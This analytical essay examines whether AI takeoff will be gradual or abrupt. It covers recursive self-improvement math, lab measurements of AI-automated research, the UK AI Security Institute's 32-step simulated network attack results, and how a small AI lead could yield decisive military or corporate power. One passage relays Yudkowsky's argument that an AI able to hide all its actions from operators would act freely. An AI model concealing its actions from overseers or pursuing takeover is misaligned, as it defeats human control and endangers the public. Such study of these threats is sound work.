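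Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it does anything useful. An investment boom is therefore different from the acceleration in Christiano's third step, which comes from what AI produces. But he did expect the investment to come first, and he told Yudkowsky that manufacturing would shift towards computers while other production stood still or fell. The 3.3% fall in housing investment in the third quarter fits that prediction, and Rainey says that data centres were squeezing out home building. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates, so the fit may be partly a coincidence.

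Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), expects American growth in 2027 to depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending, driven partly by AI and defence.

### What each side should infer

Ordinary economic growth is not evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, because Christiano's model also predicts almost no effect on world output when AI revenue is a thousandth of it. The investment boom is mild evidence against Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that AI revenues in the trillions and investment on that scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. But revenues are still far from the trillions, and he allowed for a hundred-billion-dollar AI industry within ten years.

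Those who agree with Christiano can point to revenue and investment as the early signals he described. Time is a problem for their view, because a four-year doubling of world output has to finish before the first one-year doubling starts. For a one-year doubling to begin at the start of 2031, output would have to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. If growth followed the pattern in the table, it would be about 7% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 50% in 2030.

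Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 should therefore doubt that growth figures will give years of warning, unless they also expect growth to become extraordinary very soon. Christiano accepted a version of this point when Yudkowsky asked what would follow if everything changed by 2025. He said that some of his important assumptions would have failed and that he would not have much confidence in the prediction. Someone who expects the same transformation in the 2040s has much more reason to rely on the prediction, because weaker AI would have time to spread through the economy first.

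## When AI speeds up AI research

AI could speed up AI research well before it speeds up the economy. Better models would help build better ones, so progress could become extremely fast without a jump. This feedback loop is the strongest reason to think that a continuous takeoff could leave outsiders too little time to respond.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. AI's growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of research. But once AI does about as much research as people do, nearly all further growth comes from AI, and total research effort can multiply within a year or so.

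### How the loop works

Economists usually start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be the amount of research input. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

Here the exponent λ measures the payoff from extra research. If λ is 1, twice as much research produces twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted. The exponent β measures how quickly further gains get harder. When λ is 1, each doubling of software quality takes the same amount of research if β is 0, and twice as much as the one before if β is 1.

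In industries from farming to semiconductors, the difficulty of making further gains has risen so quickly that steady progress has required ever more research, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). When people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether progress speeds up then depends on

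r = λ ÷ β,

the ratio at the centre of Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Each time research input doubles, software quality eventually doubles r times. If r is above 1, each improvement supplies more extra research than the next one needs, and the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they come more and more slowly, even though AI is doing all the work.

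Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough. But a low r in one field may not rule out an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several fields whose discoveries help one another, and find that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

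### How much warning a smooth path gives

Suppose r is above 1 and the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The table compares fractions of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Doubling | Months taken (0.8) | Ends in month | Months taken (0.5) | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 6 | 18 |
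| 3 | 7.7 | 29.3 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 35.4 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 40.3 | 0.75 | 23.3 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 44.3 | 0.4 | 23.6 |
| Limit | | 60 | | 24 |

If the fraction is f, all the doublings together take 12 ÷ (1 − f) months. In the model, capability grows smoothly on both paths and becomes infinite after 60 months on the first and 24 on the second.

Suppose an observer becomes convinced that something unusual is happening once a doubling takes at most half as long as the first. On the 0.8 path, this is the fifth doubling, which ends about 20 months before the limit. On the 0.5 path, it is the second, which ends 6 months before the limit. Our example government, which needs 18 months to respond, would just have time on the first path and would be a year late on the second.

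The second path is extreme. If λ is 1, a fraction of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 1.5, but a fraction of 0.5 requires a β of 0, which means further gains never get harder. Progress could be that fast only if AI researchers became better as well as more numerous, or if something else offset the rising difficulty.

An observer who recognised the change sooner, when the second doubling took 9.6 months instead of 12, would have 38 months left on the 0.8 path, almost twice as many. But so small a change would be hard to distinguish from noise. Analysts took 15 to 20 months to establish that progress had sped up in 2024, even though the pace had nearly doubled.

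Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit would slow growth before the date when the model reaches infinity. Chips can run only so many AI researchers, and software can become only so efficient. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises another limit, the time it takes for better AI to improve research and for that research to produce still better AI. Growth can approach infinity by a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. On the 0.5 path, the tenth doubling would take about 17 hours, which leaves little time to plan, train and test a new AI model. If no doubling could take less than three months, the eight doublings after month 18 would take 24 months instead of 6, and the government would have enough time after all.

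These limits help only if they slow progress before the decisive advantage arrives. Suppose a lab gains the advantage after ten doublings, when its AI is about a thousand times as capable as at the start. This happens 13 months after the observer is convinced on the 0.8 path, leaving the government 5 months short. The 20 months to the model's limit therefore overstated the warning time, even though that limit could never be reached.

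In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion, following the full automation of AI research, would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. Their estimate depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, on the returns to further research, and on how close software already is to its limits.

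Governments would not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A response that takes 18 months today might take longer then, because officials would have many other new developments to deal with.

### Slight help, then great help

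Defenders of continuity have a good reply, which is that AI will help researchers slightly, then modestly, then greatly before it can replace them all. People will notice research getting faster at each stage. The feedback must be strong for the loop to run away, so there should be an earlier period of weaker feedback that serves as a warning.

How long the warning lasts depends on how much AI's share of the work speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

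Suppose the share of research work that AI can do rises by one percentage point a month. Research takes 50 months to reach twice its original speed, another 25 to reach four times and another 12.5 to reach eight times. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as on the 0.5 path, even though automation advances at a steady rate. Anyone who tracked AI's share of the work would have years of warning, but anyone who waited until research was several times faster would have much less.

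This calculation leaves out the time AI takes to do its share and the new work people must do to manage it, and it treats every task as essential. Still, it suggests that defenders of continuity should care more about how much work remains for people than about how much research has sped up so far.

### What the labs have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first figures from an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI collaborates at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction,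 and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

This is a large change for six months, but the index is a prototype. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution.

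The jump from 1% to 26% may also be partly a threshold effect. A task counts towards the 26% only when Claude can do most of it, so a modest improvement could have pushed many tasks past that threshold at once. The percentage also doesn't measure how much Claude contributes to research progress, because the decisions that people still make may matter more than the work they hand over.

Anthropic reported a much smaller effect on speed. The company judged in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This fits Amdahl's law, since AI could be involved in nearly all the work while the parts that still needed people kept the overall pace below double.

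METR's November assessment gives a higher and more recent figure. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports their conclusion that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

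The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared the growth in the abilities of Anthropic's models with growth in an earlier period. METR's figure also came about two months later. It is hard to check because, as Diario Popular notes, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR's estimate also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

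Outsiders could not have seen this acceleration in public results. Epoch AI's trend for the best models from all companies was still a straight line in September. One company can speed up without changing that line if it starts behind the leaders or has not yet released its best models. METR found evidence of the acceleration because Anthropic gave METR's researchers inside access.

In early September, OpenAI had also reported on its efforts to automate research, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving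 AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is a fair objection to the claim that an explosion has already begun, but it is weaker evidence about the next year. Scores on a hard test can stay flat while the underlying ability improves, as the S-shaped curves of earlier benchmarks showed.

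### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR's central estimate is that the pace doubles, and a doubling would convince the observer in our example. But the observer assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last, and a lab can instead double its pace once and then continue at the new speed.

Cunningham and colleagues try to tell these cases apart. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. Its occurrence depends on the product of three numbers:

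(software gain per unit of research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of software) > 1.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The economists set the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at about 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and the ECI. The second must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point gain on the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 sped up its research by at least 15%.

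The economists' best estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. The economists think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, partly because research needs more than labour.

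This is the most careful calculation available, but a different estimate of software progress could reverse its result. The paper cites estimates ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to ten times a year. If the figure is ten and research input still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The loop would then already be self-sustaining, if the staff's estimate of their own productivity is right. If they are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point, well below either threshold.

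A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in software from outside the loop eventually causes a further 0.56%, which causes another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This feedback could roughly double the pace of progress without running away, so METR's estimate and the economists' calculation could both be right.

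The second number seems to be rising, which is more worrying. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

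In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's later estimate suggests that this view was already becoming outdated. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the economists write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They call their calibration "very loose" and want labs to publish more of the data it needs.

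The acceleration might also be narrow, because the loop requires only that AI get better at improving AI software, a mostly digital task whose results computers can often check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration that also covers most practical work. A company could then pull far ahead in software and mathematics while its models improved much more slowly in other areas, and the economic signs of takeoff would be even weaker.

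### Chips, experiments and people

The best reason to doubt a runaway loop is that AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips as well as think of them. Labs already use a lot of computing power for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case where computing power has about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour has one-third. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would then raise research input by only 26%. The effective return to extra labour would fall to about a third of its value, which is below 1, so progress would slow down even with unlimited help from AI.

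That would be a strong argument if we could trust the weights, but they come from labs where people did most of the thinking. A lab with a million AIs doing research might choose its experiments better, or learn as much from smaller ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. METR found that Anthropic had sped up by more than its growth in computing power could explain, which is mild evidence against the bottleneck, at least so far.

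Chips may also limit how much a lab gains from a good idea. Much past progress in algorithms has helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only until they catch up with the computing power available for training. After that, AI could keep inventing better algorithms, but they wouldn't raise capability until the lab acquired more chips. Higher revenue would pay for those chips, but that part of the loop is slower because somebody has to make and install them.

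Even with enough chips, experiments take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates searchers that differ only in how well they choose which idea to test next. If an ordinary searcher picks the best idea a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random, a perfect one can be at most ten times as fast. A more intelligent searcher wastes fewer tests, but each test still takes just as long. When each test took 100 times as long, the perfect searcher's total time rose from about 9 units to about 900.

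Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. A researcher can test some changes to an algorithm in minutes, but may not know whether they work at full scale until a long training run ends. The loop will therefore probably run much faster than one in drug development, but much slower than the later doublings on the 0.5 path.

The third bottleneck is people. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company's internal study, published in October, found the same problem more widely. By August, the agents employees directed ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) cautions that running time is not proof of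 useful work. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could have taken more than half the working week.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Work on setting up and supervising AI also rose from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This suggests that people now considerably slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which supports the view that progress will be gradual.

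But a company can remove this bottleneck much more quickly than it can build a data centre. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for a person, letting it continue without asking would make that session up to five times as fast. The overall gain would be smaller, since employees can run several sessions at once and some of their instructions are valuable. Still, a lab under pressure from a rival could decide to check its agents' work less, and its research might speed up within days without any new model for outsiders to test.

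If AI removes only some of the bottlenecks, it may produce a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is rapid for a while, but even if that stage eventually needs no computing power, the total falls only by half. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of model training than at others.

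A spurt and the start of a runaway loop could look the same from outside, and perhaps from inside too. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A government that responded fully to every doubling of the pace would probably raise some false alarms. If it waited for a second doubling, it would have about 10 months left before the model's limit on the 0.8 path, and 3 on the other.

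## When a small lead becomes decisive

A decisive advantage could arrive abruptly even if AI abilities grow smoothly, outsiders can measure them, and there is no runaway feedback loop. This could happen because an AI owner's power over rivals may not grow in proportion to the AI's abilities.

In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky uses concealment to argue that a small difference in capability can completely change how an AI behaves (Yudkowsky and Christiano). An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would notice the rest, while one that can hide everything is free to act. The two may be only hours apart in development. He also argues that someone slightly better than everyone else in a contest can take most of the prize, and asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as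 Amazon.

### Three ways a lead can turn into power

A state's lead can translate into power in at least three ways. The table gives invented numbers for each, with the lead in months of progress over the nearest rival and power on a scale from 0 to 100. A power score of 75 is enough to be decisive.

| Lead | Proportional | Diminishing | Step-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 months | 50 | 75 | 10 |
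| 18 months | 75 | 88 | 90 |
| 24 months | 100 | 94 | 100 |

Economic strength may grow roughly in proportion to the amount of useful AI labour a country has. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country's power depends on how capable its AI is and how many chips are available to run it. A country with twice as much useful AI labour could get about twice as much work done, and its rivals would notice each increase.

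Returns diminish when there is a limit to how well anyone can do a job. An AI that spots 95% of the tanks in satellite photographs is much more useful than one that spots half of them, but going from 99% to 99.9% would rarely change the outcome of a battle.

When partial success is worth almost nothing, a growing lead gives little advantage until it is large enough for success, and then the advantage jumps. A state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival, for example, has to disable nearly all of its weapons, since the few that survive could still destroy several cities.

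These shapes give rivals very different amounts of warning. Suppose the lead grows by one month every two months, and rivals become alarmed when the leader's power reaches 25. They then have 24 months before it reaches 75 on the proportional curve, 19 on the diminishing curve and 6 on the step-like one. Our example government, which needs 18 months to respond, would be a year late in the last case, even though the lead grew at the same steady pace in all three. (Many diminishing curves would level off well below 75, so the lead would never be decisive.)

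A government could start preparing long before its rival's power reached 25 if it could measure the lead and knew where the step was. But nobody knows where the steps are, as with OpenAI's log-perplexity figures.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, draws on interviews with senior national security figures and makes a similar distinction. AI may improve gradually as a country puts more resources into it, or abruptly. The paper adds an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity.

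Whether the benefits of AI come gradually or suddenly can affect what states do before any of them has an advantage. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of them permanently behind. The weaker nation can try to cripple the leader's AI, or it can wait. It loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits come gradually, but attacking first becomes more attractive if AI will soon give the leader a decisive advantage. Believing that there is time to respond is therefore stabilising, and a state that wrongly expected a sudden decisive advantage might start a needless war.

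### Where the steps might be

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might pinpoint mobile missile launchers on land, or make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. It might also lead to a missile defence that could stop a rival from striking back.

Submarine detection is an example of how the effect could be sudden. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea and a rival can find each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, the rival has about a 0.1% chance of finding all ten. If it is 90%, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%, and if it is 99%, about 90%. Most of the strategic effect comes from the last few percentage points of detection.

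Pruet and colleagues also use submarines to show how poorly military plans could hold up if technology advanced faster. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines being hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. They offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast, and say that current evidence is not enough to quantify how much AI will speed up military science.

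The gains from better planning can also come in sudden steps. Some military operations contain traps, in which the first few moves look attractive and the harm appears only several decisions later. Suppose a trap can be seen only by looking eleven decisions ahead. An AI that looks ten decisions ahead will fall into it, while one that looks twelve ahead can avoid it or set it for someone else. Improving from five decisions to six would make no difference. This example probably exaggerates the suddenness, because a real campaign has traps of many depths, and an AI that looked a little further ahead would avoid a few more of them.

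Hendrycks and colleagues fear a cyberweapon that could destroy infrastructure, but to be decisive it would also have to work all at once. An attack that disabled a tenth of the power stations would do serious harm, but the defenders would learn from it what they had to fix.

### A measured case: the 32-step network test

Nobody has measured how an AI lead turns into power between states. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a simulated attack on a company's computer network that the British government's AI Security Institute built to test AI models. The institute estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take human experts about 20 hours.

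According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in a 32-step exercise and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10.

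The average number of steps rose by a little over a third, while complete successes went from none to 30%. The three complete attempts account for most of the rise, since the other seven averaged about 18 steps, hardly better than Opus 4.6. Some late steps in the exercise may be much harder than others, so that a model that gets past them tends to finish.

As in the earlier example of a 100-step task, counting only completed attempts would have given no warning. Counting the steps completed did give warning, because models were already getting halfway. But the step count did not show how much better a model had to be to finish, and Opus 4.6 had come out only about two months before Mythos Preview.

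The institute had also been tracking the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun (AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The people best placed to give warning knew that AI was becoming more capable, but they had to keep revising their estimates of how fast.

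Completing this test is also a long way from disabling a country. The institute gave the models access to the network at the start. The simulation had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. If good defences stop nearly all such attacks, AI that could disable a country may be much further away.

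### How far ahead Mythos was

OpenAI caught up quickly on some measures. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). On the hardest of the institute's isolated tasks, it scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Many people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated its lead.

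Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also too easy for both models to reveal much difference. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, the April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

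If the two central estimates are right, Anthropic led OpenAI by about four months in this one field. Their ranges overlap, so the true gap could be much larger or close to nothing. Epoch AI published its analysis on 11 June, more than two months after Anthropic's announcement, so a four-month lead would have been half over before outsiders had a good estimate of its size.

### What four months could be worth

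A lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster. In terms of progress at the old pace,

value of a lead = length of the lead × speed-up.

If progress runs at ten times the old pace, a 4-month lead equals 40 months of old progress. At the old pace of 14 points a year on the ECI, that would be about 47 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this reasoning to argue that a gradual takeoff might still leave one project able to take over the world. He began with Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then borrowed chess's Elo rating system, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had that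 much of an advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

If a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between 4 months and 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought leads of that size were common in technology, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive advantage. (He also wrote that a six-month lead would then be worth 15 to 150 years. By his own multipliers it would be worth 5 to 50.)

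The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country 30 years ahead would have had an army, factories and trained people to go with its technology. Even so, if the Germany of 1939 had been moved back to 1910, as Kokotajlo imagines, its tanks and aircraft would soon have needed more fuel and spare parts than the industry of 1910 could supply. An AI company 30 years ahead in software would start with even less of what it needed to fight a war.

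### Whether anyone could keep such a lead

Christiano expects slightly worse AI to be almost as useful in war. If he is right, a close rival would not be helpless. He also argues that leads become harder to obtain as they become more valuable. If progress becomes 30 times as fast, a 12-month lead is as hard to obtain as a 30-year lead was before, because the leading project must have made 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace that nobody else has made.

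Kokotajlo later accepted much of this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that "my original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Now suppose that most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, representing discoveries that everyone can use. The distance grows only slightly while the cars go much faster, so the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

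Suppose one lab is four months ahead when progress speeds up tenfold. If each lab relies only on its own discoveries, the second lab still reaches each point four months after the first, and the gap grows to 40 months of progress at the old rate. If nearly all discoveries are public, the gap stays at about four months of progress at the old rate, which the second lab can now cover in 12 days. Whether a four-month lead becomes overwhelming or trivial depends largely on how much of the speed-up the labs share.

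The research feedback loop matters here because a lab that speeds up by using models only it has does not speed up its rivals. Those rivals may have similar models of their own, as OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern suggests. Kokotajlo's correction is most convincing when progress is spread across many organisations, and much less convincing when a single lab's AI does a large part of the world's research. He thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

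Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree less about countries than about companies. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replies that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, without having to fight it. Few people would recognise the early stages of that as an AI takeover.

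### Rivals close behind

Several things could stop a small lead from becoming decisive, or at least slow it down. Some of them would also warn outsiders.

The nearest rival is often close behind. Epoch AI has estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. At the current pace, that is less than 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a leader needed a year to turn its advantage into power, much of the world would reach the leader's original position before the year was over.

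Open models also provide evidence, because anyone can test them and learn roughly what the leading labs could do four months earlier. This evidence would be much less useful if the leaders sped up. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, open models would trail the best ones by what used to be 40 months of progress. The four-month figure also doesn't cover models that companies have not released.

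A rival can have the leader's information and still be behind. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. In AI, a similar delay would come from having to find enough chips and people who understood the methods.

### Countermeasures

Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find weaknesses in their own software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for its use. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

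Epoch AI could not tell how much of this surge in recorded vulnerabilities came from a better model and how much from spending more on the search. Earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses, and Mythos Preview found only one minor problem in curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software. Still, the episode is encouraging because defenders got to work before most attackers had access to anything comparable. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities also gave outsiders a sign they could measure.

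But the defenders had this head start because Anthropic gave it to them. A government that wanted a decisive advantage would keep the model secret, and its rivals would have to find the same weaknesses without knowing they needed to hurry.

Even with plenty of notice, institutions can take a long time to adopt a defence. Pruet and colleagues cite quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The mathematician Peter Shor published the method in 1994, but the American standards agency didn't announce a competition for replacements until about two decades later. Organisations then needed several more years to switch.

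Hendrycks and colleagues propose a harsher countermeasure, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and this would deter it from trying. The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time, so it depends on warning but does not provide it.

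### Building and using the advantage

Of the things that could slow a leader down, building physical equipment is the most likely to give outsiders a useful warning. Suppose an AI designs a network of sensors that could find every submarine in an ocean. Its owner would still have to manufacture the sensors, place them across a vast area and keep them working. If this took four years and rivals noticed the work after one, they would have three years to respond. Missile defences would also need factories, launch sites and tests that are hard to hide. AI might shorten the work by improving manufacturing, but the first few factories would have to use existing machines and workers.

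Military habits also slow the adoption of AI, though less visibly. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that can't do so to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Slow adoption delays both the leader and everyone who needs to respond. From outside, an army that has failed to adopt a new system may be hard to distinguish from one that is about to succeed.

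The leader also has to be confident that its advantage will work. In the submarine example, a country that could find each vessel with 99% reliability would still have about a 10% chance of missing at least one. Few governments would accept that risk of nuclear retaliation for the sake of dominance. The 10% figure is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that detection failures are independent, and one unsuspected flaw in the sensors could hide several submarines at once.

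Such doubts might hold a leader back for years, but they give outsiders no warning because they exist mainly in private assessments. They could also disappear quickly if a better model or a successful secret test convinced the leader that its plan would work, and rivals would see no change in its forces.

A cyberweapon would avoid more of these obstacles than any other route. It needs no new factories, its owner can rehearse the attack on a simulated network, and a failed attack is less likely to bring nuclear retaliation. Rivals and defenders might still catch up within months, but that would give the owner a reason to use the weapon soon.

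## What leaks from AI labs and what stays inside

A lab or government with a decisive cyberweapon would want to hide it until it was ready to use. According to the third premise of the continuity case, the attempt to hide it would probably fail, because AI labs cannot keep large advances secret.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected teams to trade useful ideas or let them leak, so that no single team would get far ahead. The same argument applies to today's labs, because researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies and like to publish, and rivals copy whatever works.

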